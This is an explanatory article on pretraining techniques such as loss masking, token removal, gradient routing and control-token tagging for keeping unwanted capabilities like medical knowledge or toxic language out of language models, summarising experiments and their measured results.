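# Loss masking and gradient routing: training on flagged text without leaving the capability in the model

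## What options lie between deleting flagged text and tagging it?

Loss masking and gradient routing are two ways of training a language model on text that the developer does not want the finished model to reproduce or use. Both are used during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its abilities from billions or trillions of words, mostly from the web. Some of that text insults people, reveals private details, or could help a reader make a pathogen. A developer can use a classifier to flag such passages. The two familiar ways to handle them are to delete them (data filtering) or to keep them with a warning label (tagging). Loss masking and gradient routing fall somewhere between the two.

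### How a model learns from text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining consists of one exercise repeated an enormous number of times: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how badly an attempt went. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed:

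loss at position *i* = −log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

The loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave the right token, so it is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard objective as the sum of these log-probabilities over every token of every document, so a token in an insult counts as much as a token in a recipe.

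Each training step has a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the network processes the tokens layer by layer, with each position drawing on the positions before it, and outputs probabilities for each next token. The backward pass works back through the layers to calculate, for each of the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers, often billions of them), which way a small change would lower the loss. These directions make up the gradient, which an optimizer uses to adjust the parameters before the next batch.

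During training, a token serves as a target when the model has to predict it and as context when the model predicts later tokens. Ordinary pretraining uses every token in both roles, but developers don't have to.

The forget set is the data that teaches a capability the final model should lack, and the retain set is the data that teaches capabilities it should keep. Small research models cannot do anything very dangerous, so experimenters use a harmless topic as a stand-in for the forget set. For example, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) try to keep medicine out of a model while leaving biology in.

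### One document, five treatments

Suppose a developer wants a model without medical knowledge, and the training data includes a magazine profile of a retired country doctor. Forty sentences are about her village, her horse and her quarrels with the county. One says she gave patients with failing hearts digitalis, a foxglove extract that strengthens the heartbeat. The next says the foxglove grew behind her kitchen. A classifier has flagged only the digitalis sentence.

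Data filtering usually deletes the whole flagged document, including any harmless text in it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered this way to remove biology related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter used only a keyword list and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

Token removal is more precise than deleting a whole document. Rathi and Radford replace each flagged token with a placeholder and set the loss at that position to zero. The rest of the document remains, but it can be missing context. For example, a profile might still mention the foxglove behind the kitchen after the text explaining it has been removed.

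Loss masking keeps the flagged sentence in the training data. Its tokens still go through the forward pass, but the developer sets their prediction loss to zero, so training never rewards the model for producing them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, call their version SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. The next, unflagged sentence still counts in full toward the loss, and the model can predict "foxglove" there more easily if it has understood "digitalis" in the flagged one. The main uncertainty about the method is how much medicine the model learns this way.

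Gradient routing keeps the digitalis sentence as both target and context but changes the backward pass. *Gradient Routing* (2024) defines the method as masking gradients according to the data, so that chosen examples update only chosen parts of the network. The developer reserves some parameters for the forget set, lets flagged text update only those, and deletes or zeroes them after training (ablation). A lone flagged sentence is an awkward case for this method. Routing can in principle be done token by token, but in the main experiment of *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues sort whole Wikipedia articles, and they put doubtful cases in an unlabelled pool that updates the entire network. A profile with one medical sentence might well end up in that pool.

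Tagging, also known as conditional training, keeps the document and puts a control token beside the flagged sentence. The model trains on the full document and learns what sort of text goes with the token. When people use the model, the developer leaves out that token or supplies its opposite.

| Treatment | Does the model see the sentence? | Does training teach the model to predict it? | Where does the learning go? |
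|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | No, and it loses the rest of the profile too | No | Nowhere |
| Token removal | No, only placeholders | No | The rest of the profile updates the whole network |
| Loss masking | Yes, as context | No | Later, unflagged tokens update the whole network, partly by way of the flagged ones |
| Gradient routing | Yes | Yes | Into reserved parameters that the developer later deletes |
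| Tagging | Yes, with a label | Yes | Into the whole network, tied to the label |

### What filtering gives up

Filtering has a good record, so a more complicated method needs a justification. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated ability in their filtered models, and filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

Deleting flagged text tends to weaken the model on closely related subjects too. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical documents, amounting to a fifth of the tokens, from a corpus of educational web pages. They then compared the resulting model of about a billion parameters with one trained on unfiltered data. Loss on the correct answers to test questions rose by 1.27 in medicine, as intended, and by only 0.03 on general questions, but it also rose by 0.44 in biology. This side effect would matter to a developer who wants a good biology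 assistant that cannot help with pathogens.

Some of this loss comes from crude classifiers. Shilov and colleagues put the recall of O'Brien's hazardous-biology classifier at 98% and its precision at 44%, so it catches nearly all of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. A stricter threshold would flag fewer harmless documents but miss more hazardous ones.

Even an accurate document classifier can remove too much, because the unwanted passage may be a small part of an otherwise acceptable document. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which could produce basic French even though it was trained on English documents with only occasional French phrases. A document filter would have to delete a lot of English to remove those phrases. Rathi and Radford compared document and token filtering by training 521-million-parameter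 models with 3% to 50% of tokens filtered out. For the same drop in medical performance, token filtering consistently reduced biology performance less than document filtering did.

That result favours working at the level of tokens, but it does not show why the model should still see the flagged tokens. One reason is that a model may need to recognise bad text in order to deal with it, as a content moderation system needs to recognise insults. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report results that lend this some support in *Safety Pretraining*, using models of 1.7 billion parameters. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) on school mathematics. A model pretrained on raw web text complied 38.8% of the time, while one pretrained only on the pages with the safest rating complied 43.8% of the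 time.

Rathi and Radford got the opposite result for medicine, where their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered baseline did. Both findings can be right, because toxicity is largely a way of behaving that a model has to tell apart from acceptable behaviour, whereas a model can decline a question about drug doses without knowing any doses. The recognition argument therefore looks strong for insults and harassment but much weaker for hazardous knowledge.

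### What tagging leaves in

Tagging avoids all of these losses because it keeps all the text. Control codes were used to steer language models before the current concern about dangerous capabilities, and their best-known application to unwanted text is by Korbak and colleagues. They scored every sentence of a 3.32-billion-token corpus with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" control token in front of it. They then trained a 124-million-parameter model on the whole corpus and started its output with the "good" token. According to the implementation notes in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), they also set the probability of both control tokens to zero during generation in the toxicity experiments, so the model could not generate the "bad" token partway through. The average toxicity score of its output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 under standard training.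 Filtering also reduced bad output, but on two of the study's three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) later extended the idea by putting each document's web address in front of its text, and reported up to 33% faster pretraining. Maini and colleagues scattered a warning token through unsafe passages and, at generation time, discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token. After the mathematics fine-tuning, their model complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for a conventionally pretrained model that was trained on the warning token only during instruction tuning. The warning token probably does not explain the whole difference, because the compliance rate was also about 8% for their full recipe, which added rewritten versions of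 unsafe pages, model refusals and moral lessons to the training data.

Wang and colleagues object that control tokens work by first teaching a model to generate high-risk text and then holding it back. Korbak and colleagues' training objective supports this, because it includes the full loss on every "bad" sentence. A model that fits its data well is therefore good at writing toxic sentences after the "bad" token, and anyone who holds the weights can supply that token. People without the weights can still use prompts to draw out more toxic text. When Korbak and colleagues set another language model to write provocative prompts, the toxicity of the replies was still rising after ten rounds, though it stayed well below the standard model's, by up to a factor of ten.

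Labels can be made harder to override. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the two labels with 844 and feeds them in through a separate encoder, so the running text can't change them. Its 3-billion-parameter model kept following its labels under adversarial prompts that defeated the comparison methods. This gives better control over what the model produces, but the model still trains in full on the labelled text, and whatever that text teaches stays in the weights.

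### Three ways for a capability to be missing

A model may fail a medical exam for different reasons. It may never have learned the medicine, because its training taught it no more of the subject than the retained text alone would have. It may have learned the medicine in parameters that the developer then deleted. Or the capability may be suppressed, meaning that the model still holds it in the parameters it runs on but something keeps the model from showing it. A capability could be suppressed by a withheld tag, by training the model to refuse, or by unlearning, which means changing an already trained model until it performs badly on the forget set.

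An exam score doesn't show whether a capability is absent or only suppressed. Researchers usually check with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the model on forget data and measure how quickly the capability returns. A suppressed capability should return faster because the model doesn't have to learn it from scratch. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) fine-tune on a small amount of data, 512 text sequences in their main experiments, to check whether capabilities are "truly removed rather than merely suppressed".

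Slow relearning is usually good evidence that a capability is absent, but Glarou and Jaggi found an exception. They trained a model on a filtered corpus and, once every 50 steps, added a step that raised its loss on some of the removed medical documents. At about a billion parameters, this model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model on such text. A model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million. The same filtered model needed 0.15 million after treatment with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, a common unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of forget data). Active suppression made the medicine harder to learn, but it would be odd to say that it left the medicine twenty times more absent than filtering did. Relearning speed is evidence about which state a model is in, but the state itself depends on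 what training put into the parameters and what became of it.

The natural way to judge whether a capability is absent is to compare the model with one trained on perfectly filtered data, with every forget passage removed and every other passage kept. Roland and colleagues similarly treat separately trained, data-filtered models as the gold standard. Nobody has a perfect filter for the web, but perfect filtering is possible with an artificial corpus. Shilov and colleagues built one from children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. Every label is correct because they made the translations themselves.

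Such a reference model may still have some ability on the topics removed from its training data. Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories with certain topics left out. On stories about deadlines, one of the omitted topics, it did as well as the unfiltered model had done after 65% of its training, presumably because a story about a deadline has mostly the same content as other stories. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Calling a capability absent therefore means only that the parameters hold nothing of it beyond what the retained text teaches. Other methods should be compared with the filtered model's score, which may be well above zero.

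Data filtering and token removal aim to keep the model from ever learning a capability, gradient routing aims to delete the capability after the model learns it, and tagging aims only to suppress it. Loss masking is harder to classify because the model is never trained to predict the flagged tokens, but it still reads them and is trained to use them when predicting other tokens.

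## How does loss masking work, and what do masked tokens still teach?

Loss masking changes a single term in the training objective. Give each token *x*ᵢ a label *l*ᵢ, equal to 1 for flagged tokens and 0 for all others. The masked loss of a document is then:

loss = −Σᵢ (1 − *l*ᵢ) · log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

For a flagged token the factor (1 − *l*ᵢ) is zero, so its term drops out and the sum effectively runs over the unflagged tokens. Training therefore makes no correction to the model's prediction of "digitalis" in the country doctor's profile, whether the model gives it a probability of 1% or 90%. Flagged tokens still appear to the right of the conditioning bar, as context for later tokens.

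Under this formula, loss masking differs from deletion only where unflagged text follows flagged text. If a classifier flags an entire document, every term is zero and the model learns nothing from it, just as if the developer had deleted it. The model also learns nothing from a flagged passage at the end of a document, because there are no later tokens to predict from it.

Researchers had already used masked losses for other purposes. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) used one in *Rho-1* to make training more efficient. They trained a reference model on high-quality text, measured how far the main model's loss on each token exceeded the reference model's, and included only the 60% or 70% of tokens with the largest excess in the training loss. In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) introduced a "goldfish loss" that skips a scattered fraction of tokens, such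 as one in four, to stop models from reciting their training data. After 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles, a 7-billion-parameter model trained conventionally could recite 84 of them, while one trained with the goldfish loss could recite none. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports similarly low recall in models of up to 8 billion parameters with only 2% of tokens skipped.

Models trained with the goldfish loss can still learn from a text they are unable to recite. When Hans and colleagues added Wikipedia to the training data of a smaller model, its score on a set of yes-or-no questions rose as much with the goldfish loss as with the ordinary one. This is unsurprising, since most of each article still counted toward the loss.

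### Zero loss or a penalty

Wang and colleagues treat masking as one case of a more general objective. Writing *p*(*x*ᵢ) for the probability of the token given everything before it, the SLUNG loss is:

loss = −Σᵢ [ *l*ᵢ · *f*(*x*ᵢ) + (1 − *l*ᵢ) · log *p*(*x*ᵢ) ]

Unflagged tokens keep the ordinary loss, and flagged tokens get whatever function *f* the developer chooses, as long as it doesn't make the model more likely to produce them. Wang and colleagues test two choices. Masked SLUNG sets *f* to zero, which gives the formula at the start of this section. Unlikelihood SLUNG sets *f* to log(1 − *p*), which penalises the model for assigning probability to the flagged token. The loss is the negative of *f*, so the penalty is about 0.01 if the model gave the token a probability of 1%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%.

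Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced the unlikelihood loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop text generators from repeating themselves. At each step, they kept the ordinary loss on the correct token and added a penalty on tokens that had already appeared. In SLUNG, the penalty replaces the ordinary loss on a flagged token.

If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless sentence, masking only loses the chance to train the model to predict it, whereas the unlikelihood loss trains the model away from writing it. When Wang and colleagues trained on toxic Reddit posts, they masked both "definitely toxic" and "possibly toxic" sentences. They applied the unlikelihood loss only to the definite ones, because penalising the doubtful ones made the model slightly worse.

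### How later tokens train the model on a masked one

The models in these experiments are transformers, which first convert each token into an embedding, a list of numbers stored for that token. Each layer turns the list at each position into a new one, called the hidden state, partly by using attention to bring in information from earlier positions. In attention, the layer computes a query, a key and a value at every position. The more closely one position's query matches an earlier position's key, the more of the earlier position's value the layer mixes in.

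Take the profile again, with the digitalis sentence masked and the next sentence, about the foxglove behind the kitchen, left unflagged. The backward pass reaches the masked word like this:

1. The word "foxglove" in the second sentence has no flag, so its loss counts in full.
2. To predict "foxglove", the model mixed in some of the value at "digitalis". The backward pass therefore calculates how a different value there would have changed the prediction, and how a different key would have changed the amount mixed in.
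3. The key and the value came from the hidden state at "digitalis", which the lower layers built up from the word's embedding. The gradient runs back through all of them, and the optimizer adjusts the embedding and the weights involved.

A masked token therefore still trains the model through other tokens' losses. Wang and colleagues' argument for SLUNG is that training shapes the hidden state at a flagged word only to help predict unflagged words, so the model should come to understand the flagged word without learning to write it. Most flagged tokens receive gradient only through attention. The last token in a flagged passage also receives some directly, because the model uses its hidden state to predict the next token, which is unflagged.

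In the foxglove example, the model probably learns very little medicine through this channel. The flagged sentence describes digitalis as a foxglove extract, so the model can do well on the next sentence by copying the word, without using any pharmacology. It could learn more if the next sentence said that the patient's pulse was steadier by morning, because representing digitalis as something that acts on the heart helps predict "steadier". The channel teaches medicine to the extent that unflagged text depends on the medical meaning of flagged text. A classifier that flags generously will also catch much of that dependent text, which reduces how much medicine the model learns this way.

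### What token removal closes off

Token removal blocks this channel by replacing every flagged token with the same placeholder. The gradient from "foxglove" still runs back through attention, but it now ends at the placeholder's embedding, so the embedding of "digitalis" gets no gradient from this sentence.

Placeholders make the text less coherent. The model still has to predict "foxglove", but only from what is left, such as the doctor, the village and the horse, so training strengthens weak or accidental connections. The placeholders still show where the flagged passage was and how many tokens it had, and a model can learn that a run of them usually means the passage was about medicine.

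Rathi and Radford note the opposite risk with masking, that the model may form useful representations of the flagged tokens. Their comparison of masking with removal is a good test of how much this matters, because the two methods treat the loss identically and differ only in what the model sees. When they retrained 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical text, the model trained with removal needed roughly four times as much of it as the model trained with masking to match an unfiltered model. Seeing the flagged tokens apparently teaches the model some medicine, or at least makes medicine easier to learn later.

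### Why masked words become less likely

Training with masking usually makes a model less likely to produce a flagged word, even though masking never penalises the word. This happens because of the way a language model turns scores into probabilities.

At each position the model computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

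*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

Probabilities sum to 1, so one token can gain probability only if others lose it. The gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to token *j*'s score is *p*ⱼ − 1 if *j* is the target and *p*ⱼ otherwise. (Welleck and colleagues give the same expression with the sign reversed.) The optimizer moves against the gradient, so a negative gradient raises a score and a positive one lowers it.

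Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, all equally likely, and the next word is "foxglove". The last column of the table shows the probabilities after a step of size 1 applied directly to the scores. Real training changes the parameters that produce the scores, and by much smaller amounts.

| Token | Probability before | Gradient on its score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| foxglove (the target) | 25% | −0.75 | 47.5% |
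| digitalis (masked wherever it occurs) | 25% | +0.25 | 17.5% |
| lavender | 25% | +0.25 | 17.5% |
| parsley | 25% | +0.25 | 17.5% |

When another word is the target, training lowers the probability of "digitalis" along with those of "lavender" and "parsley." The scores of "lavender" and "parsley" will rise again when those words are targets. Masking stops "digitalis" from being a target but leaves it as a possible next token at every unflagged position in the corpus, so training pushes its score down and never up.

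The downward gradient on a token equals the token's probability, so it shrinks as the token becomes less likely. At a probability of 0.1%, the gradient is only 0.001. Masking can therefore make a word rare in the output, but it can't rule it out.

The same arithmetic shows what the unlikelihood loss adds. If "digitalis" is the flagged next word and the model gives it a probability of 25%, the penalty puts a gradient of +0.25 on its score and about −0.083 on the score of each of the other three words. "Digitalis" gets the same +0.25 when "foxglove" is the target, but the penalty applies it in the context where "digitalis" belongs and where the model is most likely to say it. Under masking, the gradients on "digitalis" all come from other contexts, and they affect the flagged context only to the extent that the model treats the contexts alike.

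In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on the unmasked tokens was enough to make a model use the masked names less. They fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors with the names masked. The original model had often copied the names from the questions, but the fine-tuned model mostly answered with "he" or "she" or left out the subject.

Names are a favourable case because the developer can mask them every time, which isn't true of most words. Rathi and Radford point out that "virus" may belong to virology or to computer security, and that only the context shows which. An accurate classifier will flag the word in an article about influenza but not in one about hacked laptops, where it is an ordinary target and training raises its score. Long words raise a similar problem if the vocabulary splits them into common pieces. If "digitalis" is split into "digital" and "is",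 training on other text frequently raises the scores of both pieces. Masking should therefore suppress rare technical terms much more than common words with a medical sense. For common words, the result depends on how well the model distinguishes the two senses.

The same news article often appears on many websites, and if the goldfish loss skipped different tokens in each copy, the model could learn the whole article by combining them. Hans and colleagues prevented this by using the preceding tokens, preferably 13 of them, to determine whether to skip the next one, so identical passages always have identical gaps. A hazardous-content classifier doesn't guarantee this consistency. It may flag a sentence in one document and miss a paraphrase in another, and the model then trains on the full paraphrase.

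### What the surrounding sentences give away

A model can still learn medical facts even when medical sentences are flagged with perfect consistency. Suppose the flagged sentence is "She gave old Harker digitalis for his failing heart", and the profile continues: "By Sunday the swelling in his ankles had gone and he could climb the stairs again. She made his wife count the drops, because a neighbour had doubled them and died." The later sentences contain so little medical vocabulary that a classifier could easily fail to flag them. The model would train on them in full, with "digitalis" still in its context. It can learn that the drug relieves swollen ankles and breathlessness, and that twice the dose may kill.

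Token removal also leaves these sentences in place, but without the drug's name, so the facts are about some unnamed drops. Masking connects the facts to the name, but only in one direction, because the model is trained to predict the effects from "digitalis" and never "digitalis" from the effects. A user who asks what digitalis does should therefore get a better answer than one who asks what to give for a failing heart. This suits a developer who wants to keep certain words out of the output, but it is a poor defence against someone who already knows a toxin's name and wants to find out how it behaves.

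One profile would teach a model very little of this. The larger worry is that a model could combine the thousands of such hints on the web. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility, citing research on out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts from its training data that don't appear in the prompt.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, designed their experiments with censored training data in mind. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between well-known cities and five places identified only by number, such as "City 50337". The model trained on about 5,000 observations per place, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single distance would reveal the place. Afterwards the model could say that City 50337 was Paris, and it answered questions about the country and the local food well above the baseline. A model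 without this training essentially failed when given up to 200 of the observations in its prompt, which suggests that the fine-tuned model had inferred the city during training.

Treutlein and colleagues counted the loss only on the model's replies, which is effectively loss masking. In the format they show, the label "City 50337" was in the question and the reply was just a distance, so the model saw the label but was never trained to predict it. The model learned what the label meant through the attention channel, entirely from predicting the tokens that came after it.

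The Paris result doesn't show that a masked model can reconstruct medicine, because GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new label to that knowledge. A model whose training masked all of medicine has no such knowledge to draw on. Some of the other tasks did require learning something new, such as estimating that a particular coin lands heads 70% of the time, but a single number is much simpler than a treatment protocol. The model was also unreliable at these tasks, and on one it failed to learn some of the mathematical functions behind its training examples. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) lists a related finding that models can infer the behaviour that fine-tuning is teaching them.

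Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, give a better idea of which facts are likely to affect a model's behavior. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, always answers in German. They then asked the model to reply as Pangolin, using prompts that didn't mention German. When the training data only repeated each description, accuracy was about 0%. When it included paraphrases, up to 300 per description, the model could often do the task. It had only partial success when the prompt identified the chatbot by its company instead of its name, which required combining two facts.

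If pretraining works similarly, whether a model learns a masked fact should depend heavily on how many different ways unflagged text hints at it. Gardening guides, detective novels and warnings to dog owners all mention that foxglove is poisonous, so masking the medical sentences will do little to keep that fact out of a model. But an obscure laboratory procedure may leave almost no trace outside the documents that describe it. This is fairly good news for developers who worry about pathogens, since the details they most want to withhold tend to be obscure.

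It is unclear how far these encouraging results extend to larger models. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared them, and Berglund and colleagues' scores rose with model size. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering became more effective as their models grew, but their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that Berglund and colleagues used. The trend may not hold for models that are much better at piecing hints together.

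## What does a model trained with masked loss still know?

Two groups of researchers have trained models with a masked loss for opposite purposes. Wang and colleagues mask toxic language but want the model to keep understanding it, as a moderation system must, while Rathi and Radford mask medicine so that the model won't learn it. Both groups largely got what they wanted. Their findings are compatible because they mostly tested for different kinds of knowledge, and where their tests overlap, the results agree.

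### Toxic language

Wang and colleagues used OLMo 1B, a one-billion-parameter model whose training data and checkpoints (copies saved during training) are public. Its developers had rigorously filtered the data for toxic content, so the model had seen very little toxic text. Wang and colleagues went back to a late checkpoint and reran the last 1,020 steps of training, about 4 billion tokens, replacing some of the original documents with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. The Reddit text came to about 212 million tokens, or 5% of the total.

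A document can fail such a filter because of a few sentences, so a classifier scored each sentence separately. It labeled sentences totaling 34 million tokens as definitely toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 97 million as harmless. The masked model received all of this text as input, but only the harmless sentences counted toward its loss. Masking covered 54% of the Reddit text and about 3% of the model's total input during the rerun.

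The comparison models differed only in how they used the Reddit text:

- The control was the original OLMo 1B, which had none of it.
- The toxic baseline trained on all of it with the ordinary loss.
- The low-risk baseline trained on the harmless sentences alone, with the toxic ones cut out.
- The unlikelihood model trained on all of it, with a penalty in place of the ordinary loss on definitely toxic sentences.

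Wang and colleagues tested what the models would write by giving them 2,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scoring the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. They used linear probes to test what the models understood. A linear probe is a simple classifier that sorts texts into two groups using a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's hidden state. If the probe sorts well, the hidden state already contains the distinction in an easily readable form. The researchers trained the probes on 8,000 examples from CivilComments, a set of online comments with toxicity labels, and tested them on another 2,000. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

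Wang and colleagues plot the results without giving exact values, but the order is clear. The toxic baseline wrote the most toxic text. The control wrote the least, and its hidden states were the worst at separating toxic comments from harmless ones. The masked and unlikelihood models wrote significantly less toxic text than the toxic baseline, and their hidden states separated the comments better. The pattern held after Wang and colleagues trained all the models to follow instructions.

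The low-risk baseline is the most informative comparison. Both it and the masked model were trained to predict the harmless Reddit sentences, but only the masked model also had the surrounding toxic sentences in its context. The low-risk baseline was no better than the control at recognising toxicity, so the masked model's improvement must have come from having the toxic text as context, and not just from training on more Reddit text.

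It is harder to explain why masking beat ordinary training on the same text. One possible reason is that the probes read the model's last layer, where the hidden state is used only to predict the next token. In the toxic baseline, training adjusts that state partway through an insult to predict the next word of the insult. In the masked model it doesn't, so the last layer may keep more of the general information from earlier layers, such as the fact that the passage is hostile. Probes on the middle layers would help test this.

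Masking reduces toxic output but doesn't eliminate it. In a shorter experiment with 1 billion training tokens, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. As the amount grew, the masked model became better at recognising toxicity. Its own writing also became more toxic, though the increase was much smaller than the toxic baseline's. We would expect this if the classifier misses some hostile sentences, or if harmless sentences from hostile threads share the threads' tone. They trained only one model per setting in this experiment, so small differences may be noise.

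The masked model also predicted ordinary Reddit text well. Its perplexity on unseen harmless Reddit documents was 17.14, compared with 17.41 for the toxic baseline and 18.78 for the control. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) The unlikelihood model, at 17.91, did worse than the masked model and the toxic baseline, perhaps because the penalty pushed it away from Reddit's general style. All the retrained models did equally well on the kind of data they were originally trained on.

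These results are good evidence that masked text improves a model's representation of toxicity, but weaker evidence that the model would make a good moderator, because the probe is a separate classifier with its own 8,000 labelled examples. A developer could attach such a probe to the model and use it to screen comments. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the model itself would answer correctly when asked if a comment is abusive.

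### Facts about people the model can't name

Wang and colleagues' experiment with invented authors also tested factual knowledge. The authors come from TOFU, a question-and-answer dataset, and because they are invented, OLMo 1B could not have known anything about them beforehand. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it for three passes on the answers alone, with the authors' names masked, and then asked it the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded its replies.

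| Model | Replies containing an author's name | Fully correct | Partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B without fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Fine-tuning with names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on names | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of fully correct replies by 24.7 percentage points, and masked fine-tuning raised it by 17.3, or 70% as much. Some of the gap may come from the grading. GPT-4o, which graded the replies, may have been stricter with those that said "she" where the reference answer gave a name. Wang and colleagues checked its verdicts against their own on only 15 replies, all from the ordinarily fine-tuned model.

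The experiment shows that a model can use a masked word to retrieve unmasked facts. If the prompt contains "Roshni Rahman", the masked model can output that she writes chick lit, although it almost never outputs her name. But the model trained on those facts with the full ordinary loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn a fact from a masked sentence, which is the question that matters for medicine or pathogens.

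Masking a few sensitive tokens keeps them out of most replies, but the model can still recite some of the text around them. This limits what masking can do for copyright, one of the uses Wang and colleagues have in mind. For example, the training answer on the crime writer Jaime Vasquez says critics praised three things about his work. When asked about his reviews, the masked model repeated the first two word for word and changed the third, while the model trained with a penalty on names repeated all three.

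*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms (2026)* reports a related success with a single masked word. The corpus for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, contained an invented marker word throughout. The developers masked the loss wherever the marker was the next token, so that the model would learn to respond to the marker without learning to write it. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the model was markedly safer by default than an otherwise identical one trained without the mask. The reason is still "poorly understood", according to the paper. As with the authors' names, developers can easily mask the marker every time it occurs, but they can rarely do this for a whole field of knowledge.

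### Medicine

Rathi and Radford masked the facts as well as the names. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. They chose this corpus because models trained on ordinary web pages did poorly on medical and biological tests even at 1.8 billion parameters, which would have left very little capability to remove.

Their definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and the drug industry. It leaves out psychology, public health, wellness, pregnancy and general biology. They trained a token classifier and a document classifier on this definition and used them to produce four series of models: one without filtering, one with document filtering, one with loss masking and one with token removal.

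The simplest test was the models' loss on medical articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Rathi and Radford also measured loss on biology papers, to check for damage to a neighbouring subject, and on papers from other fields. Token and document filtering both raised medical loss, and token filtering raised it more at every model size.

### How to read a compute slowdown

A rise in loss is hard to interpret by itself. Few people have a sense of whether an extra 0.5 is a lot. Rathi and Radford therefore convert it into a compute slowdown, which expresses how much training effort the filtering wasted as far as medicine is concerned. They calculate it like this:

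1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their medical loss against the computation used to train them. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line, because loss falls roughly as a power of compute: loss = *k* · *C*^(−α).
2. Train a filtered model with an amount of compute *C*₁ and measure its medical loss.
3. Use the line to find the smaller amount of compute, *C*₂, at which an unfiltered model would have the same medical loss.
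4. Divide *C*₁ by *C*₂. A slowdown of 10× means that an unfiltered model gets equally good at predicting medical text with a tenth of the compute.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal, the slowdown was over 7000×. With document filtering it was about 30×.

For Rathi and Radford's models, 7000 times less training compute means about 84 times fewer parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, and they scale the two together, at the standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Compute therefore grows with the square of the parameter count, and √7000 is about 84.

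| Treatment of the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Compute slowdown | Unfiltered model with the same medical loss (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 1× | 1.8 billion parameters, 36 billion tokens |
| Document filtering | about 30× | 330 million parameters, 6.6 billion tokens |
| Token removal | over 7000× | 22 million parameters, 430 million tokens |

A model with 22 million parameters can barely write a coherent paragraph on any subject. So on medical text, the model trained with token removal performs like a very primitive language model, while the one trained with document filtering performs like a small but usable one.

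The body of Rathi and Radford's paper makes clear that the 7000× slowdown is for removal. In the abstract, they attribute it to token filtering, a term they use for both masking and removal, so the figure is easy to misattribute. They plot a curve for loss masking but report no slowdown figure for it.

There are two further reasons not to take the figure too literally. The smallest model in the series has 61 million parameters, so by the same arithmetic it took about 900 times less compute to train than the largest. A 7000× slowdown is well beyond that, so Rathi and Radford probably had to extend the line below the smallest unfiltered model they trained. The conversion also magnifies differences in loss. If α were 0.05, doubling the compute would reduce the loss by 3.4%, a 30× slowdown would correspond to a loss 19% higher, and a 7000× slowdown to a loss 56% higher. That difference is still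 big, but it looks much smaller than the one between 30× and 7000×.

### Exam scores and written answers

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss on medical text is a biased test of masking in particular, because the mask acts directly on that loss. A masked model could have learned a lot about digitalis and still predict the word poorly. They therefore gave their 1.8-billion-parameter models multiple-choice exams, after fine-tuning them on about 122,000 general questions to teach them the format.

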